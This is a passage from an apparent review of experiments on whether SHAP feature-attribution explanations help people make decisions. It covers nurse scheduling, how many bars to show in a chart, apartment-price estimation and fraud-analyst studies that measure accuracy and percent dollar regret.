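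The extra persuasion didn't always help people tell good advice from bad. People with no AI experience who saw a text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with AI experience resisted wrong advice better when they had a text, but with bar charts they still followed it 59% of the time.

Nurses have more reason to care about their own shifts than paid participants have to care about a student they will never meet. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded how often nurses in a Taiwanese hospital looked at SHAP explanations. A model estimated how much work each nurse could take on, and a separate program used these estimates to draw up the monthly schedule. All 156 nurses had an hour of training that covered how to interpret SHAP.

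During the six months of use, 82 of the 156 nurses (53%) viewed the explanations regularly, defined as at least once per scheduling cycle. That is a low threshold compared with reading an explanation for every case, and nearly half of the nurses didn't meet it.

Nurses who looked at the SHAP explanations more often were also more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456. The researchers point out that satisfied nurses may be more willing to look. The schedules had also become fairer. Novice nurses made up 27% of the staff, and their share of night shifts fell from 42% to 27%. That change could have pleased nurses whether or not they looked at the explanations, and the study had no comparison group that used the new system without them.

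Shia and colleagues surveyed nurses but didn't test whether they understood the explanations. Of the 156 nurses, 122 said that SHAP helped them understand their shift assignments. At least 40 of those 122 didn't view the explanations regularly, though they may have looked occasionally or had a manager show them one when they complained. The SHAP values explained the model's estimate of how much work a nurse could take on, but the final schedule also depended on staffing rules and other nurses' preferences, so a nurse could read the chart correctly and still be wrong about why she was working on Saturday night.

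## How many features to show

A model may use dozens of features, and someone who reviews loan applications all day is unlikely to read dozens of bars for each one. Designers therefore often show only the features with the largest SHAP values. The shorter chart is quicker to read, but its bars no longer account for the whole prediction.

### What a shorter chart leaves out

Suppose a model with eight features has a base value of 20%, and the SHAP values for one applicant are 12, −9, 6, −4, 3, −2, 1 and 1 percentage points. They add up to 8, so the predicted risk is 28%. If we ignore the minus signs, they add up to 38, which is the total absolute attribution. A reader who sees only the largest bars gets this much of the explanation:

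| Bars shown | Sum of the bars | Share of absolute attribution | Sum of the missing bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 32% | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | 55% | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 71% | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 82% | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 89% | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 95% | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 97% | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 100% | 0 |

A loan officer who adds the top two bars to the base value gets 23% instead of the predicted 28%. Adding the top five bars gives the right total, but only because the other three SHAP values cancel out. With a sixth bar, the total is wrong again. Each extra bar covers more of the absolute attribution but doesn't always bring the sum closer to the prediction.

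Designers can make the bars add up correctly by adding one for "all other features". After the top two bars, this extra bar would be 5 points long, because it would combine four features that raise the risk by 11 points in total and two that lower it by 6. One of these hidden features contributes 6 points by itself, more than the combined bar shows. After the top five, the extra bar would have no length, and a reader could easily conclude that the remaining features had no effect, when one lowered the risk by 2 points and two raised it by 1 each. Using two extra bars, one for the remaining features that raise the risk and one for those that lower it, would avoid this.

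The SHAP software limits how many features its plots show by default, but developers can change these limits. The waterfall plot has at most ten rows. In SHAP's example of a model that predicts high incomes, the plot shows the nine largest SHAP values and combines the three smallest in a tenth row. The bar plot also has at most ten bars. The decision plot, which draws the running total of the SHAP values as a line, shows 20 features, according to SHAP's documentation.

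The force plot instead names a feature only if its SHAP value is more than 5% of the total absolute attribution. For the loan applicant, the cut-off is 1.9 points, so the plot would name six of the eight features. This kind of rule adapts to the case, whereas a limit of ten rows treats an applicant with one decisive feature the same as an applicant with 20 minor ones. But showing fewer bars when a few features dominate won't necessarily reassure the reader, since the fraud analysts studied by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tended to be less confident when the attributions were concentrated.

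SHAP's documentation doesn't cite any experiments in support of these limits. The most useful experiment would show people the same prediction with two, five or ten SHAP bars and measure their decisions. The studies below are indirect evidence about how many bars to show, because each one changed the model, used another kind of explanation, hid facts about the case, or measured only reading and ratings.

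### Apartment prices from two features or eight

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), did measure decisions, in four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the results.

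One version of the model used only two features. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, that gives $1,015,000. The other version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so that participants would get the same advice from either.

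Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predicted price, so with two versions of the model there were four groups. All participants could see all eight facts about each apartment, even if they had the two-feature model. The first experiment, with 1,250 people, also had a fifth group with no model. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's actual sale price.

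Having fewer features helped people predict the model's output. They were most accurate when they saw the coefficients of the two-feature version and least accurate when they saw those of the eight-feature version, where hiding the coefficients led to better predictions. Eight multiplications are hard to do in your head, and people who saw only past predictions may have relied on a rough sense of what apartments cost.

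Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people didn't follow a two-feature model with visible coefficients significantly more closely than an eight-feature model with hidden ones, though the researchers had expected them to. The result was the same in the first experiment and in a repeat with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country. They had planned the first experiment to detect a gap of $50,000 or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

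In the third experiment, 999 people estimated every price before they learned about the model or, for one group, the human expert. This let Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculate the weight of advice, which again didn't differ significantly between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one.

In the first experiment, participants were more confident in the predictions of the two-feature model with visible coefficients, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant when the experiment was repeated. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its errors were smaller than the participants'. People with any version of the model also did better than people without one, so the benefit came from the prediction itself, as in the score-only comparison.

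### When the model was wrong

One experiment tested whether people would notice a model's mistake by using an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, well above a sensible estimate, because it added over a million dollars for the bathrooms.

In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The number of features had a statistically significant effect on these estimates in the second and third experiments but not in the first, so it may have affected how people handled the error.

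The coefficients did no measurable harm in the third experiment, where people had already thought about the apartment and settled on their own price. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, and tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Without a warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated price. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant.

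Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this information overload, which seems a strong term for a display with two coefficients and one subtraction. People may also have found the price more acceptable because they could see how it was calculated. Either way, the problem occurred with only two features displayed, so cutting a SHAP chart to two bars might not prevent it. Warning reviewers about unusual cases, or asking for their own estimates first, seems more promising.

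In a study by Bussone and colleagues, primary care physicians diagnosed balance disorders with the help of a computer system. Physicians who saw a comprehensive list of the inputs behind a diagnosis over-relied on the system compared with those who saw less detail, according to a summary in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020). This is a reason to be careful with long explanations, but the result may not apply to SHAP, because the physicians saw a list of relevant symptoms rather than a chart of how much each one contributed.

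### A smaller model and a shorter chart

The two-feature apartment model is different from a chart that shows two features of a larger model. The bathrooms, the floor area and the subtraction are all a reader needs to get the apartment model's exact prediction. The top two bars of the loan chart leave out six features that together add 5 points. Leaving out those bars limits what the reader knows about the loan model but, unlike removing the features from the model itself, doesn't change how it works.

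Readers can therefore fail to adjust for a fact the model didn't use, or adjust for one it already counted. Participants with the two-feature apartment model could see six facts that the model didn't use, and they would have been right to adjust for any that mattered. A loan officer with a two-bar chart might assume that the model also left out the applicant's job history because the chart has no bar for it. If the model did use job history, and the officer raises the risk estimate because of a recent job loss, the job loss counts twice. A row for "all other features" at least shows the officer that the model used more than the two features in the chart.

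Alqaraawi and colleagues object that the results on how well people predict a model's output don't generalise, because anyone can work out a linear model's output by simple multiplication. This is a fair criticism of the advantage people had with two visible coefficients. In the linear model, a bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price of every apartment, but the SHAP value for a low income can differ between applicants, so learning two bars from one chart wouldn't let people predict the next case in the same way.

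The objection is weaker against the other results. People could check the model with a little arithmetic, yet they still didn't follow it more closely when it was right or correct it better when it was wrong. A partial view of a more complicated model probably wouldn't help them much more.

### How long people take to read more bars

A long chart also takes time to read, which matters to someone with a queue of cases. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) measured how long people took to study explanations of a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 features. Some features appeared as curves on small graphs and others as straight lines or bars. The researchers told participants to memorise them because they would have to answer questions without seeing the charts.

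The researchers used the reading times of 305 people to estimate how much time each chart element added. If their formula uses natural logarithms, as is usual in statistics, each extra bar added about 5% to the reading time. Tripling the number of bars from 4 to 12 would then make reading take nearly 50% longer. By the same formula, a typical curve added about as much time as three bars.

These figures are only a rough guide to SHAP charts. The bars showed coefficients, so people had to multiply each one by the feature's value to get its effect, and memorising a chart is different from glancing at it before a decision. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts. They came from a pool of 1,318 people who attempted the survey, and had to score at least 80% on a chart-reading test to take part. Less skilled readers might slow down much more as the chart grows.

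Abdul and colleagues then compared three kinds of explanation with 398 people who passed the same test. One group saw only bars, another saw only graphs, and a third saw a mix of the two, with curves for the features that most needed them. People read the bars and the mix faster than the full set of graphs, and remembered them better. But with the chart in front of them, people who saw only graphs were best at calculating how much the price would change if a feature changed, and people who saw only bars were worst.

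The quickest chart to read was therefore the least useful for this question. To help people answer what-if questions, a designer may do better to replace several bars with one curve than to just remove the bars. Participants didn't have to make decisions with the charts, so we don't know whether better answers would have improved their judgements about house prices.

### Whether people want more detail

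People don't necessarily prefer the shortest explanation. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate short texts explaining a model's credit-risk predictions. Each text mentioned one, two or three features. Some participants saw the simplest type, "Because X, the prediction is P", with features chosen by LIME. Others saw counterfactual explanations, or a more complicated type that combined a change that would alter the prediction with one that wouldn't.

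People rated texts with two or three features as understandable over 80% of the time, compared with under 75% for texts with one. They rated the texts as detailed enough about 35% of the time with one feature, 50% with two and 60% with three.

The researchers describe two features as a "sweet spot" for understandability, because texts with three scored slightly lower on average. That average combines three types of explanation with different trends. The simplest texts, which are closest to a SHAP chart, were rated more understandable with each added feature. Ratings of the counterfactual explanations hardly changed, and the complicated explanations became harder to understand. Because no text had more than three features, the study can't show how many would make an explanation based on feature attributions too long.

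Liedeker and colleagues also didn't check whether people understood the texts they rated, and an explanation can seem clearer simply because it gives more reasons. But in Chen and colleagues' furniture pilot, where the task had right and wrong answers, participants struggled with three or more features.

### When a short chart also hides the facts

SHAP's bar and waterfall plots show each feature's value next to its name, for example an income of €24,000. If a plot leaves out a feature's bar, a reviewer who has no other view of the case can't see that value. A 2026 experiment gives some idea of what people do when they have less information about a case.

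In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI system. The houses had ten features, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and energy efficiency. One group saw no explanations, a second saw importance scores for the features, a third saw counterfactual explanations with a single alternative value for each feature, and a fourth saw counterfactual explanations with ranges of values.

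In the last part of the experiment, participants decided whether to estimate each house's price themselves or let the AI do it. When they could see all ten features, the group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the groups with importance scores or single values didn't. In half of the trials, the researchers hid three of the features. All four groups then chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanations no longer made a significant difference.

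Relying on the AI was usually sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. It would be less sensible if the AI was wrong and one of the hidden facts would have revealed the error. For the invented New York apartment, for instance, the clue was the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model didn't use, so a chart of that model would have had no bar for it.

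Röber and colleagues hid facts about the house but didn't shorten any charts, so their experiment can't show how many bars to include. It does suggest that researchers who test shorter charts should keep the facts of the case on the screen, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. Otherwise, the researchers can't tell whether people changed their decisions because the explanation was shorter or because they knew less about the case. Putting a complete table of the applicant's details next to a short chart also makes sense in practice.

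### Choosing features that people understand

A chart with only five bars can still be hard to read if people don't know what the features are. Charts usually show the features with the largest SHAP values, whether or not readers know what they are. If a patient sees that serum creatinine raised a prediction, the length of the bar is of little use unless the patient knows that serum creatinine is measured with a blood test.

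One solution is to prefer familiar features before training the model. In *Improving Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues took the ten features that best predicted an outcome and kept the five that people found most understandable. In a questionnaire, people had rated how well they understood each feature, how it is measured, and how it relates to the outcome. The researchers tried this on telephone customer data for predicting who would switch companies and on medical data for predicting who smokes, but did not test the resulting explanations on users.

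In a second study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), the researchers collected about 30 new ratings for each feature. They then trained two models on each dataset, one with the five most predictive features and one with five that were both predictive and understandable. To predict smoking, the second model used age and weight in place of serum creatinine and a liver enzyme. Both models used height, gender and haemoglobin.

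The researchers turned the SHAP values into sentences that listed the features supporting the prediction, in order of importance, and then any that counted against it. Sixty people saw pairs of explanations for the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone customers (62%) and 200 of 300 for smoking (67%).

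Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The explanations with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher on the telephone customer data and 0.08 points higher on the smoking data, and neither difference was statistically significant. People may notice an unfamiliar term more when a familiar alternative is next to it. In practice, a reviewer would see only one of the two explanations, so the separate ratings are closer to normal use. Neither test measured whether people understood the model.

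Choosing understandable features cost almost nothing in accuracy compared with choosing the five most predictive ones. Using only five features at all was more costly for the smoking model. This table gives balanced accuracy, which for smoking is the average of the share of smokers and the share of non-smokers that the model classifies correctly:

| Features in the model | Telephone customers | Smoking |
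|---|---|---|
| All (19 and 24) | 73.3% | 83.1% |
| Five most predictive | 75.35% | 75.40% |
| Five predictive and understandable | 75.25% | 75.54% |

The top row isn't a perfect comparison because Rossberg and colleagues used default settings for the models with all the features but tuned the smaller ones. This difference could explain why the smaller models did better on the telephone customers. Tuning should also have helped the smaller smoking models, yet they were still more than 7 points worse. A hospital might not accept that loss for a simpler explanation.

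It could instead keep all 24 features in the model and show only the familiar ones in the chart. That would preserve the model's accuracy but could hide the main reason for a prediction. If the liver enzyme had the largest SHAP value, a chart without it would make less influential features look like the main reasons or put most of the explanation under "all other features". A short description of the enzyme next to its bar would avoid both problems, though the chart would take longer to read.

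The best choice also depends on the readers. Members of the public rated the features and explanations, but a doctor would have no trouble understanding a feature such as serum creatinine. Rossberg and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from the people who will use the explanations, so the same model might need one chart for doctors and another for patients.

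## Reviewing alerts and suspected fraud: three experiments from 2019 to 2022

Banks and online shops use models to raise alerts about suspicious payments, and people then check whether each alert is justified. A SHAP chart could help by showing that an alert was raised for a bad reason, or by drawing attention to a fact the reviewer would have overlooked. Three studies published between 2019 and 2022 tested whether such charts help, and each included a condition in which participants saw the model's score without a SHAP chart.

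### Students checking a model's alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested 159 people in three groups. The first group, 102 students on an introductory machine-learning course, judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year.

For each of ten cases, the students first saw five features, the base value and the model's confidence score, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. They answered, then saw the same case with a SHAP explanation and answered again. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it.

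The difference wasn't statistically significant, but that could mean the study had too few participants. Weerts and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. They concluded that SHAP changed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. In a separate round of cases, the students rated their mental effort at 4.74 out of 9 without SHAP and 4.81 with it, a difference that also passed the equivalence test.

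People who see a case twice may stick to their first answer, so the second experiment showed them all the information at once. Two more groups, 57 people in total and mostly graduate students, judged a model's predictions about whether pupils at two Portuguese schools would pass mathematics. The model used 13 features. Half of the participants saw SHAP explanations for one set of pupils, and the other half saw them for the other set.

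Again, accuracy did not differ significantly, but this result is much less precise. The odds of a correct answer were 1.13 times as high with SHAP, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 2.6, so SHAP could have roughly halved the odds or more than doubled them.

Weerts and colleagues had expected SHAP to help more when its explanations seemed sensible. To test this, they asked 20 other students beforehand how each feature should count for each pupil, and compared the answers with the SHAP values. They found no significant effect of how closely the two matched. They couldn't draw a conclusion about speed because the response times didn't meet the assumptions of their statistical test.

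### What the students used as evidence

After the first experiment, the students discussed the cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how to tell the model's correct alerts from its false ones. They relied most on the feature values, followed by the confidence score.

The students mainly used SHAP to decide how much to trust the score. They took an explanation as support for the alert if it seemed sensible, and adjusted the score in their heads if it seemed wrong. One group thought a rather low probability should have been higher, because the SHAP values showed that a capital gain had lowered it, which made no sense to them. Explanations rarely overturned what the students already believed. The students gave these accounts after the task, so they may not describe exactly what the students did.

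Weerts and colleagues worried about this dependence on the score because a model's confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. For example, far fewer than 70% of the alerts with a score of 70% may be correct. A SHAP chart wouldn't reveal the problem, since its bars add up to the score whether or not the score is well calibrated.

In the second experiment, people gave their reasons straight after each case, and SHAP visibly affected those reasons. For one pupil whose number of absences had a large SHAP value, 11 of the 29 people who saw that value mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without SHAP. The researchers found similar shifts in five of the 14 cases, but no case where people stopped considering a feature because the chart showed a small SHAP value for it.

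One of the five shifts involved paid maths classes, which had a SHAP value of only −0.01. Without SHAP, 1 of 28 people mentioned the classes, and with it 4 of 16 did. The numbers are small, but a chart may also draw attention to features the model hardly used. Noticing a feature isn't enough to improve a decision, because a reviewer who notices that a pupil was often absent still has to judge whether the model is right about that pupil.

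### Three analysts and a working fraud model

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts and a model that an online retailer was using to screen real payments. Students judging strangers' incomes, by contrast, have no experience with the task and no stake in the result. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

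The analysts reviewed transactions from November 2019 that the model was unsure about, and accepted or declined each one. The researchers chose the transactions so that half were fraudulent. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the transaction's details. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In the third, they saw the details, the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter is an attribution method for models made of decision trees. It follows a case down each tree and, at each split, credits the change in the average prediction to the feature used for that split.

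All the explanations looked the same. They listed the six features with the largest contributions, out of 111, in plain language, with red for features that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. The accuracy intervals in this table are approximate 90% intervals calculated from the number of transactions, 200 in each of the first two conditions and 300 in each of the others:

| Condition | Accuracy | Approximate 90% interval | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Mean time |
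|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 56–68% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45–57% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 55–64% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 54–63% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 52–61% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. When they also saw the score, they were 15 seconds faster per transaction but 11 points less accurate, about as accurate as a coin toss. They regained 8.7 of those points with SHAP, 7.6 with LIME and 5.5 with TreeInterpreter. With all three, they were still faster than with the data alone.

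SHAP therefore looks slightly harmful compared with the data alone but very helpful compared with the score alone. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 points. The drop in accuracy after adding the score was significant only by their lenient 10% standard (p = 0.08). Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score may have misled the analysts because all the transactions were close to the model's decision threshold, where its predictions are least certain. Each condition also used different transactions, so the score-only set may have been harder.

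The three methods often produced different explanations for the same score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. One feature appeared in nearly 90% of LIME's explanations. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three methods.

Jesus and colleagues also measured how much the analysts agreed on a few shared transactions, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.41 with the data alone, −0.02 with the score, 0.15 with SHAP, 0.30 with TreeInterpreter and 0.53 with LIME. The percentages of agreement are consistent with only about a dozen shared transactions per condition, so one or two decisions could noticeably change these values, including LIME's high one.

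### Bringing the experiment closer to the job

The same three analysts took part in a second study, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The researchers had criticised an earlier study of anaesthetists for having no score-only condition. They thought the first fraud study had the right conditions but was too unlike the analysts' real work. They kept the retailer, the model and the explanation methods, used transactions the analysts hadn't seen, and made these changes:

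| | First fraud study | Second fraud study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Possible decisions | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or escalate |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and error rates | Money lost through errors |
| Control explanations | None | Random and irrelevant |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions about confidence | None | In every condition |

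Escalating means passing a suspicious transaction to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. Without this option, an analyst who is unsure would have to guess. The researchers assumed that the senior analyst always gets the answer right but needs an extra 600 seconds.

### Why the share of fraud matters

A study in which 50% of payments are fraudulent can rank the conditions differently by accuracy from one in which 15% are, even if the analysts behave the same way. Fraudulent payments count for half of the accuracy figure in the first study but only 15% in the second, where accuracy depends mostly on letting legitimate payments through.

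We can see this by applying the error rates from the first study to a set of payments in which 15% are fraudulent. The last column also counts the cost of each kind of error in the way the second study did, as if all the payments had the same value:

| Condition | Accuracy with 50% fraud | Accuracy with 15% fraud | Share of revenue lost with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
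| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |

When 50% of the transactions are fraudulent, the data alone ranks first. At 15%, it ranks fourth, and LIME ranks first because the analysts declined the fewest legitimate payments with it. In money terms, the data alone, SHAP and LIME are practically tied. So the first study's main finding, that analysts decide best without the model, depends partly on how the researchers chose the transactions.

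This calculation assumes that people's error rates stay the same however common fraud is, which may not be true. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, mainly because people demand more evidence before they report one. In several experiments, this shift appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right.

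The fraud analysts had no such feedback in the second study, and they didn't follow the pattern. With the data alone, they caught 49% of the fraud when it was rare and 36% when it was common. They may have brought their expectations from work into both studies. In the score-only condition of the first study, they approved about 77% of the transactions, although half were fraudulent. That would make sense for people used to seeing fraud in about one reviewed payment in seven.

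### Percent dollar regret

To count errors in money, Amarasinghe and colleagues defined percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that analysts lose through wrong decisions:

$$\text{percent dollar regret}=1-\frac{\text{realised revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}}$$

A result of 0% means that every decision was right. The revenue from each decision is the value of the transaction multiplied by a weight. The researchers chose the weights after looking at the data and consulting the analysts:

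| Decision | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a legitimate payment | 4 | The sale itself, plus future purchases worth 3 times as much |
| Decline a legitimate payment | 3.2 | A 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases |
| Decline a fraudulent payment | 0 | Nothing gained or lost |
| Approve a fraudulent payment | −3 | The refund, the lost item, fees, and the risk of attracting more fraud |

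Declining a legitimate payment therefore loses 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses 3 times its value. For two payments of the same size, the missed fraud is 3.75 times as expensive. (The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign for missed fraud, and would count it as a gain at these values.)

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100 each, of which 17 are legitimate and 3 fraudulent. The possible revenue is 17 × $400 = $6,800. Now suppose the analyst makes three errors:

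| Errors | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 legitimate payments declined | 85% | $240 | 3.5% |
| 2 legitimate payments declined, 1 fraud approved | 85% | $460 | 6.8% |
| 3 frauds approved | 85% | $900 | 13.2% |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but the last analyst loses almost four times as much as the first. An analyst who approved every payment without looking at it would get the same results as the last row, including 85% accuracy, which is a problem with using accuracy as a measure when fraud is rare.

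Weighting by value also makes the measure noisier. If the single fraud approved in the middle row were worth $1,000 instead of $100, the regret would rise from 6.8% to 46%. A few large transactions can therefore strongly affect the result for a whole condition.

### No gain from the explanations

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, later reanalysed the decisions and published 90% confidence intervals for four of the seven conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues had drawn intervals for all seven in a chart without printing the numbers. The accuracy intervals below are approximate 90% intervals based on 500 transactions per condition:

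| Condition | Percent dollar regret (90% interval) | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% (plotted only) | 76.6% ± 3.1 | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Data and score | 8.9% (6.8–11.2%) | 82.2% ± 2.8 | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| SHAP | 9.7% (7.8–11.6%) | 81.9% ± 2.8 | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% (8.1–11.9%) | 80.9% ± 2.9 | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| LIME | 11.6% (8.7–14.5%) | 83.2% ± 2.8 | 38.7% | 8.0% |
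| Random explanation | 9.0% (plotted only) | 82.7% ± 2.8 | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Irrelevant explanation | 9.7% (plotted only) | 81.2% ± 2.9 | 29.9% | 9.5% |

(For the score-only condition, Martin and colleagues calculated a regret of 9.2%, possibly because they excluded different practice cases.)

The score improved accuracy by nearly 6 points (p = 0.03), mostly because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. It didn't clearly reduce the regret, because they missed about as much fraud as before, and missing fraud costs more than declining a legitimate payment.

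Adding an explanation to the score produced no significant improvement in regret, accuracy or any of the error rates. The analysts had both their highest accuracy and their highest regret with LIME, so the choice of measure matters, although the intervals overlap with those of the other conditions. In every condition, accuracy was below the 85% that an analyst would get by approving everything.

The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions (15% of the total), so the difference is about eight cases and could easily be chance. That is also too few transactions to rule out a harmful effect of that size, or a modest helpful one. The researchers didn't run an equivalence test like the one in the student experiment.

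### Slower decisions and surer analysts

The explanations did cost time. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per transaction with SHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01), and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). These averages include the 600 seconds added for every escalated case. If we take the penalty out, we can estimate how long the analysts themselves spent:

| Condition | Escalated | Mean time with penalty | Mean time without penalty |
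|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 43.8 s |
| Data and score | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38.1 s |
| SHAP | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48.1 s |
| TreeInterpreter | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 48.8 s |
| LIME | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42.1 s |
| Random explanation | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49.1 s |
| Irrelevant explanation | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 52.6 s |

By this estimate, most of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations. Of the 16 extra seconds with SHAP, about 10 were the analysts' own time and the other 6 came from roughly five more escalated transactions out of 500. The difference in escalations wasn't statistically significant.

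The analysts still felt better informed. With the data alone, they chose the top confidence rating in 12% of cases. This rose to 24% with the score, and by more than another 10 percentage points with real explanations (p < 0.001). They also rated the available information more highly with explanations, though the evidence for this was weaker.

### Explanations with nothing to explain

The random and irrelevant explanations served as placebos. Random explanations listed features picked by chance, and irrelevant ones listed details with no plausible link to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If SHAP had improved people's decisions but random features had improved them just as much, the improvement couldn't have come from what SHAP showed about the model, but it might have come from people looking at the case for longer.

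Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) had already used such a control in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, comparing attributions with a placebo explanation in a large experiment. They found that the attributions helped decision-makers only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

In the fraud study, the explanations produced no improvement, but the controls help explain the side effects. Regret was about the same with random features as with the score alone. Irrelevant explanations slowed the analysts about as much as real ones, which suggests that the delay comes from having something extra to read, whatever it contains.

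With random and irrelevant explanations, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and clearly less confident than with the real methods. They also rated the information they were given much lower than when they had the data alone, although it included all the same data. So they could tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but their decisions were about equally good with both.

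These comparisons are less certain because the analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant ones last. By then, they had more practice and may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, which could be why they were faster and escalated less with random explanations than with SHAP.

### Why the second study found no added value

The first two studies disagree less about explanations than the second paper suggests. Jesus and colleagues reported gains in accuracy over the score alone that weren't statistically significant, and Amarasinghe and colleagues, with more data, found no gain. Yet the second paper presents its result as drastically different and says that the first study found a statistically significant increase in accuracy from explanations.

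Measuring money instead of accuracy doesn't explain the change, because the explanations didn't improve accuracy in the second study either. The bigger difference is in the score-only condition. In the first study, the analysts did unusually badly with the score alone, so the explanations had a large loss to recover. In the second, the score improved their accuracy, so there was no such loss. The poor result in the first study may have been specific to the transactions the researchers chose, or partly due to chance in a sample of 200. The researchers changed the share of fraud, the available decisions and the transactions at once, so we can't tell how much each one mattered.

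An explanation also doesn't contain any new facts about the payment. The software calculates SHAP values from the model and the transaction data, and the analysts already had the data. To find out whether the explanations could have helped a perfectly attentive reader, Martin and colleagues used the same approach as Chen and colleagues' computer program for the furniture task. They trained models to detect fraud from the transaction data and the score, with or without an explanation, and calculated the regret:

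| Information given to the program | Percent dollar regret (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Data and score | 9.7% (4.7–12.7%) |
| Data, score and SHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5%) |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7%) |
| Data, score and LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1%) |

None of the explanations gave a statistically significant improvement. The intervals are wide, though, and a program trained on 1,000 transactions could miss patterns an experienced analyst would recognise.

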